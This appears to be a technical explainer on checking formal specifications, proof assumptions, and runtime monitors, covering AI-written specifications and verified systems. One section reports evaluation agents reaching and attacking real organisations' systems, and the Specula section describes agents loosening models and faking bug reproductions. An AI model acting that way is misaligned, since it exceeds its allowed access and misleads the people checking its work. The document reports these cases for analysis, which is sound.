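- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
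- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

They first learned the rules and the notation and did practice questions with feedback. They earned a little more for each correct answer, with a bonus for the best score.

On average they got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

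Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they also usually approved specifications that allowed a losing plan, which is the mistake with the worst consequences in practice. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, though the question was about all plans.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be a useful warning.

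The format also made no significant difference to how well participants judged the specifications. They saw some as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and they preferred the English. The formulas' notation was therefore probably not the main difficulty. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

The experiment was limited because the game was new to everyone and wrong answers had almost no consequences. Engineers who know their own system should do better. Still, there was little evidence that people can interpret formal specifications. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed they could, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

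They also reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which Greenman and colleagues studied students in an applied logic course and researchers, all of whom already knew linear temporal logic. Participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and left out "always" or "eventually" or added them by accident. They made many of these mistakes when translating English into logic, but did fairly well when translating logic into English. The published property for the rescue robot has a similar mistake, since it lacks the outer "always".

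Their participants also judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. They did better at this than Siu's participants did at judging all possible plans, but they also had more training and only two answers to choose from. Here too, they tended to find it harder to recognise a run that violated the formula than one that satisfied it. This suggests asking reviewers about specific runs and deliberately including some that violate the formula. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example executions beside a specification, and asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a single one is.

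### Tests to run on a specification

A vacuity check looks for properties that are true only because the situation they describe never arises. For "whenever a message arrives, the robot responds", the engineer can use the model checker to try to prove that no message ever arrives. The proof should fail and produce a counterexample, a run in which a message does arrive. If the proof succeeds, the original property is true no matter how the robot would respond to a message. For a specification written as assertions in code, the equivalent check is whether each assertion can be reached.

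Deliberately broken programs, called mutants, show whether a specification is strong enough to reject anything. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (Bugrara, 2019) proposes them as a way for ordinary programmers to test specifications of smart contracts. If we delete the waste-disposal robot's rule for dropping rubbish, the robot ends up stuck with a load, and a proof of "eventually G" should fail. If we instead replace its sensing step with one that always records zero, the robot tours the grid, picks up nothing and stops. G is still true at the end because it is about v, so the specification accepts a robot that does not clean, and the engineer learns that G should have been about m. When a specification accepts a mutant, someone has to check that the change was harmful, since some changes do not affect behaviour.

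Example traces are runs or input-output pairs that a person has already judged good or bad. The specification has to accept the good ones and reject the bad. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that searches a sorted list for a number k. It should return the first position where k occurs, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. Four plausible specifications each fail on a different example:

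| Faulty specification | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Each number in the list must be larger than the one before | It rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is a valid list |
| The list only has to have the stated length | It accepts 3, 2, 3, which is not sorted |
| The answer must be a position that contains k | It rejects −1 when k is 24 and the list has no 24 |
| The answer may be any position that contains k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, though the first 20 is at position 1 |

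The last of these would let a verifier approve a wrong program. The first is also dangerous, because a proof covers only the inputs that the specification allows, so a program that crashed on repeated numbers would pass. Papers define a "sound" specification differently. For Agarwal and colleagues, it is one that rejects everything incorrect. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls such a specification "complete" and uses "sound" for one that accepts everything correct. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" are less ambiguous.

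Checking examples by machine requires running the specification. Winikoff calls this "animation" and notes that not every specification can be run. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language, so that it compiles many logical specifications into ordinary functions that return true or false on a given example. Where possible, checking by machine is much better than reading the specification. *Intent Formalization* reports that an automatic check found a specification incomplete after expert reviewers had rated it "strong".

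### Faults in specifications of verified code

Amazon Web Services has published a C library with 169 small proofs, each checking one function. The proofs cover more than 20,000 lines of code, and Amazon reruns them as the code changes. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a year spent moving these proofs to other verification tools. It reports no new bugs in the library, although its appendix lists one function whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. It also reports several bugs in the specifications, at least three of which had been there for two years or more.

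In one proof, the programmer had written "and" instead of "or". The resulting condition could never be true, so the assertion behind it never ran. A vacuity check found the mistake. Amazon's own coverage report, which lists the lines a proof exercises, had already marked the line as unreached, but apparently nobody had acted on it. Priya and colleagues explain that such reports have no clear pass mark because some lines are unreached for good reasons.

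Another specification defined a valid memory buffer by its current length when it should have used its capacity. It therefore accepted a buffer that recorded a nonzero capacity but had no memory behind it. Ordinary unit tests could not find the mistake because every correct buffer also satisfies the weaker definition, so only a test with an invalid buffer could have exposed it. A vacuity warning led to the discovery, which prompted Amazon to review its proofs and fix many related problems.

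A third proof was supposed to check that multiplication reports an overflow, but its assertion tested for overflow in addition. To save time, the engineers had limited one input to either zero or the largest possible number, and the wrong assertion happens to be true for both. When Priya and colleagues removed the limit, the proof failed. Amazon then changed the assertion to call the verifier's own overflow test. But when the verifier compiles the library, it replaces the multiplication function with the same test, so the repaired proof no longer checks any of the code that customers run.

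Compilers also cause false warnings in vacuity checks and can hide real ones, because they duplicate some assertions and delete others that they consider unreachable. Priya and colleagues say they do not know how many specification bugs remain.

### Specifications written by AI

AI coding agents now write specifications as well as proofs, so the question of whether a specification is right comes up far more often. The answer depends a lot on what the agent reads before writing the specification.

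A language model that writes a specification from code may copy the code's bugs into it. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude. One function decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 letters, which wrongly excludes "nullptr". When asked for a specification based on the function, Claude wrote that words beginning with other characters should be rejected, so the buggy code satisfies the specification.

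Ding and colleagues instead have the AI work out what a function should do from the code that calls it and from general knowledge such as the C standard. The resulting specification required the function to recognise the language's keywords, which exposed the bug. With this method they found 522 new bugs in systems that coding agents had written and developers had tested. Because the specifications are in English and a language model does the reasoning, the method does not prove that no bugs are left.

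Giving the AI the requirement as well as the code does not fully solve the problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models programming problems in English, each with a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong. Verification against a faithful specification should fail when the program is wrong. Some wrong programs passed because the model's specification was too weak to exclude the bug, and others because it described what the faulty program did. More elaborate prompts did not eliminate either fault. Checking programs against the formal specifications also separated right programs from wrong ones less well than an existing method in which a model reasons about the code in English.

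*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a successful proof as reliable positive evidence and a failed one as ambiguous, since the fault may lie in the specification or in the prover. That is right about whether the code meets the specification, but a successful proof is also ambiguous evidence about whether the code does what people need.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how often AI agents write correct specifications from the problem alone. They used 581 programming problems and ran each specification on the official tests and on cases that human competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems. Other leading models did so for between 51.1 and 57.8 percent, and open-source models for between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. The models often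 failed on problems for which they could write correct code. These results date from May 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Measured success depends on the tests as much as on the model. It fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more varied tests, and the competitors' cases exposed faults that the official tests missed. A language model used as the judge was less reliable than the tests, missing 26 percent of the failures they caught.

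Tests can also guide the writing of a specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The system tries to prove statements that should be false, and if a proof succeeds, the model tries again. These tests exposed some early attempts that verified but allowed wrong results. In a comparison with expert solutions for 110 programs, four still had a condition on the inputs that was too weak or a condition on the result that was too strong. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores the two kinds of condition separately for Java programs, so it is clear which kind needs repair.

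Larger systems have no ready-made list of right answers. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write both a model of a system's behaviour and its invariants, which are properties that must hold in every reachable state. They applied Specula to 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB, and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The median cost was $57 and the median time was under four hours, whereas the same researchers had taken months to write similar specifications by hand.

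The first drafts were often wrong. Specula's agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and revise invariants for 36. They check that the model allows recorded runs of the real software and that it cannot reach states the invariants forbid. The second check is there because agents tend to fix a rejected run by making the model more permissive. In one case, an agent let a server overwrite its log unconditionally. The model then reproduced the recorded run but also allowed the server to lose committed data, which model checking caught.

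When the model violates an invariant, Specula tries to make the real software fail in the same way. Of the violations it tried to reproduce, 47.5 percent were real bugs. The agents traced another 48.8 percent to errors in the model or the invariant, which they corrected. This check depends on the agents following instructions. With a weaker language model, Specula "reproduced" six false bugs by putting the software directly into an illegal state.

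This process is good at finding invariants that are too strong, because they raise false alarms, but invariants that are too weak or missing raise no alarm. The agents cited code and its comments as evidence for 87 percent of the invariants and documentation for only 20 percent (an invariant could have several sources), so some invariants may repeat the programmers' mistakes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the invariants may not capture every property a system should have. Engineers could estimate how much is missing by planting known bugs in the software and counting how many the invariants catch.

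## Finding hidden assumptions by comparing a proof with tests

Even with a good specification, a proof can mislead if it relies on a false assumption. Winikoff illustrates this with an informal proof that the waste-disposal robot achieves its goal G, which is to hold nothing and have a view that shows zero rubbish everywhere. The proof is about a page long, and each step looks sound. But when Winikoff ran the robot from a wide range of starting states, it sometimes left rubbish behind, got stuck in a loop or stopped with an error.

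### A number that should keep falling

The proof defines a number that measures how much work is left, argues that the robot's actions keep lowering it, and concludes that the work must run out. The number is

M = h/2 + the sum of w(ℓ) over all locations ℓ

Here h is the robot's load, and w(ℓ) is the amount of rubbish at location ℓ, v(ℓ), if the robot knows it, or N + 1 if it doesn't, where N is the most rubbish that any location holds. Winikoff states this limit for the robot's view, but the argument works only if it holds for the real amounts. M is zero exactly when G is true.

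The four actions affect M as follows:

- **Sensing** happens only where the amount is unknown. It replaces N + 1 with a number no larger than N, so M falls by at least 1.
- **Picking up** t units lowers v(ℓ) by t and raises h by t. Because M counts only half of h, it falls by t/2.
- **Dropping** the load lowers M by h/2.
- **Moving** leaves M unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row. It goes to known rubbish and picks it up, to an unknown location and senses, or to a bin and drops its load (after sensing, if it doesn't know how much rubbish is there).

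The argument works because M counts half the load. Picking up would not lower M if M counted the full load, and dropping would not lower M if M counted none of it.

For example, suppose a grid has two squares, one with a bin and no rubbish, and the other with three units of rubbish. The robot starts at the bin carrying nothing, can carry two units, and has no information about either square. With N = 3, each unknown square counts as 4.

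| Action | M afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Sense at the bin, find nothing | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Move to the other square | 4 |
| Sense, find three units | 3 |
| Pick up two | 1 + 2/2 = 2 |
| Move to the bin | 2 |
| Drop two | 1 |
| Move back | 1 |
| Pick up the last one | 1/2 |
| Move to the bin | 1/2 |
| Drop it | 0 |

M cannot go below zero, and each fall is at least 0.5, so M cannot keep falling forever. Winikoff concludes that the robot eventually reaches M = 0 and achieves its goal.

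### Where the proof breaks

Now suppose the second square is clean, but the robot starts out believing that it holds one unit. The robot goes there and tries to pick the unit up. The amount it picks up is

t = min(c − h, m(ℓ))

which is either the room it has left or the real amount of rubbish, whichever is smaller. In this case t = min(2, 0) = 0. The load and the view stay as they were, and M falls by 0/2, which is nothing. The robot still believes there is rubbish, so it tries again, and goes on trying for ever. The same thing happens wherever the robot's view is higher than the real amount, because the robot eventually removes everything there and still believes there is more.

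The proof's claim that picking up lowers M holds only if t is above zero. The robot decides to pick up because its view, v(ℓ), is above zero, but t depends on the real amount, m(ℓ). So the proof needs the unstated premise that wherever the robot has a view, the view matches the real amount.

If the robot wrongly believes that a dirty square is clean, it never goes there, cleans the rest of the grid and stops. The proof is still correct, since M reaches zero and G is true. But G describes the robot's beliefs, so a test that checked only G would pass. Winikoff's tests checked the real floor and counted this outcome as an error.

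The view can also be too low without being zero. Suppose a square holds three units and the robot believes it holds one. The result depends on how much the robot can carry:

| Capacity | Picked up | Really left | View afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | The robot believes the square is clean and leaves two units there |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | The program uses −1 to mean "unknown", so the robot senses again and recovers |
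| 3 or 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | The robot drops its load at a bin, cleans the other squares, then halts with an error |

In the last row, the robot has cleaned the square, but none of its rules covers a view of −2. In the middle row, it recovers only because the programmer happened to choose −1 as the code for "unknown".

The other missing premise is that there is at least one bin. Without one, the robot picks up some rubbish and then has nowhere to take it. The proof checks that each rule calls for an action the robot can perform, but not that some rule always applies until the robot reaches the goal. No rule applies when there is no bin or when the view is −2.

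Adding the two premises repairs the argument. If the view is above zero and matches the floor, there is rubbish to pick up. The robot is carrying nothing at that point and has some capacity, so t is at least 1. The robot also can't take more than its view shows, so the view never becomes negative.

The premise about the view could easily be false in practice. A sensor might give a wrong reading, the robot might fail to grip something it believes it has picked up, another robot might clean a square first, or people might drop more litter. Winikoff lists other assumptions in the proof, including that paths are never blocked, the robot never breaks down and its navigation is perfect.

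### From tests to proof in small steps

Suppose tests of a program find errors, but a proof about a model of the program rules them out. The proof may have a false premise, or the model may not match the program. If the tests find nothing, there may simply have been too few of them. Winikoff's solution is to add two intermediate checks, so that each check differs from the next in only one way:

1. Run selected tests on the real program.
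2. Run the real program from every starting state within a small scope, such as a grid of four squares with at most three units on each.
3. Do the same with an abstract model, written directly from the definitions used in the proof.
4. Prove the result for the abstract model at every size.

| Comparison | If the results agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tests and the full small-scope search | The selected tests are probably sufficient | If only the search finds an error, there were too few tests. If only the tests find it, the scope is too small |
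| The real program and the abstract model | The model probably matches the program | One of them is wrong, or the model leaves out something important |
| The small-scope search on the model and the proof | The scope is probably large enough, and the proof probably states the premises it needs | If the search finds an error that the proof rules out, the proof has a missing premise or a mistake |

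A small scope makes it possible to try every case within it. Experiments on a range of models support the idea that many errors already show up in small cases, but a particular error may appear only in a larger one.

### What the robot's tests found

In the main search, each square of a two-by-two grid actually held 0 to 3 units, and the robot's view of it was either "unknown" or a number from 0 to 3. That makes 20 combinations for one square and 160,000 for four. Combining these with the capacities, loads, starting squares and numbers of bins from Winikoff's efficiency runs gives 35,840,000 starting states. Running the real program from all of them took just under 44 minutes.

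Four kinds of problem appeared: the robot finished with rubbish still on the floor, went into a loop, recovered by accident because of the −1, or halted because no rule applied. When Winikoff also allowed grids with no bins, the missing bin caused a fifth kind of problem.

For the selected tests, Winikoff generated starting states at random. Each square had a 50 percent chance of containing rubbish. The robot's view of a square was "unknown" 90 percent of the time and a random number the other 10 percent. A hundred tests found only the first two problems. A thousand tests found the first four and took less than half a second. The fifth could not occur because every grid had a bin. The halt was hard to trigger because it occurs only when the real amount of rubbish is 3, the robot's view is 1 and the capacity is at least 3.

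Winikoff took this as evidence that 1,000 tests were enough. But only the full search had shown how many kinds of problem there were. A tester who had run only the first hundred tests would have had no sign that anything was missing.

Winikoff then wrote the abstract model in Prolog, a logic programming language, searched grids of four and eight squares, and found the same errors with one exception. The model rejects a negative view as soon as it arises, so the accidental recovery and the halt both appear as a single "out of range" error. This showed that the program does not follow the model exactly, because the program treats −1 as a legitimate value.

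Finally, Winikoff enforced the assumptions in the model that there is at least one bin and that the robot's view is "unknown" everywhere at the start. The search then found no errors, including in the 3,346,110 cases it covered on the larger grid. The search and the proof now agreed, and the proof extends the result to grids too large to search.

Starting with a blank view is enough in this simple model only because sensing is always right and nothing except the robot changes the floor, so the view never becomes wrong. In a real building, someone can drop litter on a square after the robot has sensed it, which is a reason to keep checking the assumption while the robot works.

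### What this kind of search can miss

The search exposed the premise about the robot's view because Winikoff deliberately gave the robot false views. If every run had started with a blank view, as a tester might choose, even millions of runs would have revealed no errors. The efficiency runs did start with a blank view, to avoid the errors that false views cause. None of the runs included blocked paths or litter that arrives partway through, so they provide no evidence about either.

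Even within its scope, the search was not quite complete. The number of starting states implies one layout for each number of bins, though two bins on a two-by-two grid can be side by side or diagonal. The robot's rules also let it choose any suitable square to visit next, and a single run follows only one series of choices, while a model checker would try every series.

Winikoff says this one trial gives "some confidence" but does not say how much. An experiment he cites provides some related evidence. Researchers put random faults into a specification, and a random search tool found some that the model checker SPIN did not.

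The proof was also informal. Proof software would have rejected the pick-up step until someone showed that t was above zero. However, that might not have revealed the assumption, because in a model where the view starts blank and only the robot changes the floor, one can prove that the view always matches. The proof would be complete, and the assumption would be part of the model, where readers are less likely to question it.

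Engineers therefore need a systematic way to decide what to vary. Winikoff suggests listing what can go wrong, including human mistakes, in an error model and using it to guide both the tests and the model checking. Fault trees can help, since they start from an unwanted event and work back to its possible causes. Another method, by Cliff Jones, Ian Hayes and Michael Jackson, requires engineers to write down "rely conditions", which state what the software may depend on at its boundary with the world. For the robot, engineers would have had to ask what reason there was to believe that its view matched the floor. For each rely condition, they can then write a test in which it is false.

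### Hidden assumptions in larger verified systems

Much larger and more carefully checked programs have had the same kind of problem. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes such a problem in binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. It finds the middle position by adding the lowest and highest remaining positions and dividing by two.

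Jon Bentley had proved a version of this program correct in a well-known textbook and tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. In Java, an ordinary integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the two positions add up to more than that, the sum wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read a negative position in the list and fails. The failure requires a list of about a billion items, and no one expected lists that long when Bentley wrote the book. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it stayed for about nine years until it broke someone's program.

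The proof treated computer integers as if they had no upper limit. One repair is to add half the difference between the positions to the lower one, which avoids the large sum. Bloch also suggested a repair for C, but it turned out to depend on behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee.

Testing short lists would never have found this bug. To find it within a small scope, a tester has to shrink the computer's limits as well as the data. For example, if the largest integer were 127, a list of 65 items could trigger it.

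CompCert, a compiler for C, has a far more rigorous proof. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Proof software has checked that if CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program does nothing that C leaves undefined, the resulting instructions behave as the program should. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examine what this proof takes for granted. They found faults in several places that it did not cover:

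- **Printing the instructions.** The verified part of the compiler produces a data structure, and unverified code turns it into text. For one rarely used instruction, that code printed the inputs in the wrong order. In a modified version of CompCert, it printed "and" where it should have printed "nand", which gives the opposite result.
- **Copying memory.** Unverified code expands a "copy this block" command into individual instructions. On four types of processor, a wrong test in this code could make the compiler produce incorrect instructions without any warning.
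- **Describing the processor.** Some commands overwrite registers, the processor's small internal stores, that the specification listed as untouched. This apparently did no harm, because the compiler kept nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct, and ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

The third fault is the most worrying for anyone who maintains a proof. The false assumption was already there, but whether it mattered depended on code that someone might write later, and every proof would still have succeeded after that code was added.

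Random testing found the "nand" fault. The developers of the modified version generate random C programs, compile each one with both their compiler and the widely used gcc, run the results on a simulated processor, and compare the outputs. Monniaux and Boulmé also recommend moving complicated decisions out of the unverified code, so that the remaining code is simple enough to test piece by piece.

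Microsoft engineers now routinely compare a program with its model. Their Confidential Consortium Framework is a platform for cloud services that must keep a trustworthy record even if some of their servers fail. The servers use a custom protocol to agree on the order of transactions. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote a formal specification of the protocol in the language TLA+ and compared it with 63,000 lines of existing C++.

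The team used trace validation, which checks whether the specification allows what the program actually did. They added 15 logging statements to the program and ran its tests. For each log, a model checker searched for a behaviour of the specification that fits every recorded event. The logs omit some events, such as message loss, so the search allows for lost messages before each step.

If no behaviour fits, the log may be wrong, the engineers may have matched it to the specification incorrectly, or the program and the specification may actually conflict. In the last case, the team corrected whichever was wrong and then checked the revised specification again. As with Specula, the second check guards against a specification that is too permissive.

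Trace validation, model checking and random simulation together helped the team find six subtle bugs before they could affect customers. Trace validation itself revealed a serious safety bug in how servers handle negative replies. Getting most of the logs to pass took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving the model checker and working out the causes of mismatches. The checks now run automatically as the code changes. They cover only the runs that the tests produce, so the program could still differ from the specification in a situation that no test creates.

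### Tests that were not isolated

Tests also rest on assumptions. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a configuration mistake left some of its cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. These tests ask a language-model agent to break into a simulated computer system. The instructions stated that the agent had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the test environment knew at the time that this was false. In a few runs, agents gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

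In the terms used for the robot, the assumption of isolation was part of the domain knowledge K. The tests were safe only if that assumption was true. Many runs went ahead without exposing the mistake because nobody was checking for it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

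The review itself turned out to have a hidden assumption. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, but the search for those runs had missed some. In September, Anthropic reported that one of the missed runs contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. All four incidents came from test environments built by the same company.

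Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. By September it thought the agents' reasoning was also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they had reached were real. The false assumption explains how the agents could reach those systems, but not fully why they attacked them. Better isolation would have prevented the incidents without correcting the agents' behaviour.

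Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, and to monitor runs as they happen. It also wants the agent's instructions to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still tells the agent what to do if the isolation fails and the second is no longer true.

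## Monitoring environment assumptions while the agent runs

Tests can expose a false assumption before an agent goes into use, but an assumption that was true during testing can become false later. An assumption monitor detects such changes while the agent runs. To build one, engineers need a precise statement of what the proof assumed about the world, and the environment model already contains much of that statement.

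*Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) uses this to build monitors for BDI agents. Engineers write the assumptions once, and a compiler turns them into both the environment model that AJPF uses in the proof and the monitor that runs beside the deployed agent. If engineers wrote the two separately, the monitor might check something slightly different from what the proof assumed.

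### From written assumptions to a model and a monitor

The main example is a car's cruise control. The agent can receive four observations: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. AJPF tries all 16 combinations of these at every step unless engineers rule some out.

They do this in EAASL, a small language designed for the purpose. It has three kinds of constraint:

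- **When:** the agent has one belief only while it has, or lacks, another.
- **Before:** one belief or action has to come at some point before another belief.
- **Cause:** an action always leads the agent to gain, or lose, a particular belief.

The cruise-control example uses two constraints. The first, "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe", means that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The second, a "before" constraint, means that the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated.

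The compiler translates these into a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. An event here is an action by the agent or the addition or removal of a belief. The example needs only a few operators:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e : τ | event e happens, and the rest of the sequence follows τ |
| τ₁ ∨ τ₂ | the sequence follows τ₁ or τ₂ |
| τ₁ ∧ τ₂ | the sequence follows both τ₁ and τ₂ |
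| τ₁ \| τ₂ | events from τ₁ and τ₂ mix in any order |
| E ≫ τ | the events in the set E follow τ, and other events don't matter |

Let +safe and −safe stand for adding and removing the belief that it is safe, and +acc and −acc for adding and removing the belief that the driver is accelerating. The "when" constraint then has three states. In NEITHER, the agent has neither belief. In SAFE, it believes only that it is safe, and in BOTH it has both beliefs. With some repeated terms merged, the expression for the first state is

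NEITHER = (+safe : SAFE) ∨ (−safe : NEITHER) ∨ (−acc : NEITHER)

There is no term for +acc, so the driver may not start accelerating in this state. The full set of transitions is:

| Current state | +safe | −safe | +acc | −acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEITHER | go to SAFE | stay | violation | stay |
| SAFE | stay | go to NEITHER | go to BOTH | stay |
| BOTH | stay | violation | stay | go to SAFE |

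The second violation is easy to overlook in the English version of the assumption: if the driver is already accelerating, conditions must not become unsafe until the driver stops. Another car cutting in at the wrong moment would violate this assumption even if the driver were careful.

The complete expression lets beliefs and actions mix freely, and then uses ∧ to add the constraints:

(Beliefs | Actions) ∧ ({+safe, −safe, +acc, −acc} ≫ NEITHER) ∧ (the "before" constraint)

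For the proof, the compiler turns this into a Java class that lists the permitted combinations of observations, and AJPF tries each of them. The "when" constraint removes the four combinations in which the driver is accelerating and it is not safe, which leaves 12. Until the driver first accelerates, the "before" constraint also removes the six remaining combinations in which the car is at the speed limit.

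The monitor is a Prolog program that tracks the current state. The software that connects the agent to its sensors and controls reports every event to the monitor. If the expression has a transition for that event, the monitor moves to the next state. Otherwise, it reports an error.

### Cruise control with and without the assumptions

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues checked this property:

□( **B**(car, safe) ⇒ □◇( **B**(car, safe) ∨ **B**(car, braking) ) )

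Once the car has believed that it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. The requirement applies only after the car has believed it is safe because the program starts braking when the car loses that belief, which cannot happen if the car never held it.

In the original program, the agent can overrule the driver by ignoring the accelerator when conditions are unsafe and by braking even if the driver is trying to accelerate. *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study, checked the same property with a different second assumption, so the table gives both sets of results.

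| Study | Assumptions about the environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| 2021 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and the car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| 2018 | None | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| 2018 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and never accelerates and brakes at once | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

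In 2021, the assumptions cut both the number of states and the time by about 60 percent. The team also compared the generated model without constraints to a handwritten unrestricted model. Both had the same number of states, which is some evidence that the compiler works correctly.

For this program, the assumptions only save time. AJPF also proved the property without them, so if a driver accelerates in unsafe conditions, the monitor will report a violated assumption, but the proof will still hold.

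The team then changed the program so that it always obeys the driver, since many people think an autonomous vehicle should not override its driver. The property is now false in the unrestricted model, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can prevent the car from ever braking. It is still true in the restricted model, where drivers never do that, so AJPF proves the changed program correct under the written assumptions.

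In a motorway simulation, a driver accelerated when it was unsafe, and the car could crash. The monitor reported the violation immediately. The error message gave the event the monitor could not accept, "driver accelerates", and the current state, which corresponds to NEITHER. From then on, the proof no longer applied to the car.

The example shows that the monitor works, but also that a proof can provide little assurance when its assumptions exclude the dangerous case. A car most needs to brake when conditions are unsafe and the driver is making them worse. The proof of the changed program excludes that situation, and the monitor can only report it, so deciding what the car should do next is a separate design problem.

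When the alarm goes off, the second program loses its guarantee, but the first keeps it because its proof could do without the violated assumption. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues point out that a violation need not be dangerous, since a driver who presses both pedals may not cause a crash. They leave separating serious violations from harmless ones to later work. One way to start would be to repeat the proof without each assumption in turn and record which ones the result depends on.

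The "before" assumption seems to be wrong even in ordinary driving. When conditions are safe and the driver is not using the pedals, the agent accelerates the car itself. The car can then reach the speed limit without the driver ever accelerating, and the monitor would report a violation. EAASL can express a better assumption, that the car performs the action "accelerate" before it reaches the limit. The program performs that action both at the driver's request and on its own. A short test drive with the monitor running would probably have exposed the mistake.

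The 2018 study proposes using the monitor both during testing and after deployment. If the monitor detects a violation during testing, engineers can revise the assumption, generate a new model and monitor, and repeat the proof and the test. After deployment, a violation should lead to a human or a failsafe system taking over, or to further reasoning about whether the car is still safe.

The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds on average to process an event, in which time a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.5 centimetres. The average did not rise over sequences of up to 500 events, because these trace expressions never grow as the monitor works through them. The monitor also added almost nothing to memory use. The 0.5 milliseconds does not include the time sensors take to detect a change in the world or the time other software takes to turn their readings into a belief.

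### A simulated Mars rover

The same approach works on a larger example, a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. Staff on Earth make most of the real rover's decisions, and a message can take 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated rover with a Gwendolen agent that makes those decisions itself. The agent patrols a series of waypoints, skips any with too much radiation, and is supposed to keep the rover's mast and arm closed in high winds.

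The rover runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's components. AJPF can check only the agent program, so the team used other methods for the rest:

| Part of the rover | Method | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions | AJPF | If the agent sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it has arrived |
| How the agent interprets and acts on its surroundings | A model in Dafny | The agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready. Wind and radiation readings below 5 count as "fine". The rover is never at waypoint B when the radiation there is too high |
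| Messages between the agent's commands and the wheels, arm and mast | A model in CSP, a language for communicating processes, checked with the tool FDR4 | A command starts on the right component, and the sender eventually receives a result |
| Readings while the rover runs | Monitors built with the tool ROSMonitoring | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and conditions count as "fine" when both are below 5 |

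The monitors check assumptions that the Dafny proof relies on. They examine only the current run, while the other three methods cover every case in their models. The Dafny and CSP results apply to models of the software, because in 2020 the team did not consider it feasible to verify the rover's C++ and Python code directly.

The four results do not add up to a proof about the whole rover. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues did not link them, leaving that for future work. AJPF shows what the agent will believe about its position and CSP shows that messages arrive, but neither shows that the wheels have moved the rover to the right place. The simulation provides some evidence about that, but only for the runs the team tried.

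Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues used a version of this rover in their 2021 study. Its agent has eight possible beliefs from the environment, which gives 256 combinations at each step. AJPF ran out of memory without constraints, so the team added nine. For example, the mast is never both open and closed, the rover does not finish a movement until all its parts are ready, and a command to open the mast always leads to the belief that it is open. With these constraints, AJPF checked 10,438 states in 51 seconds. It proved that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and arm open.

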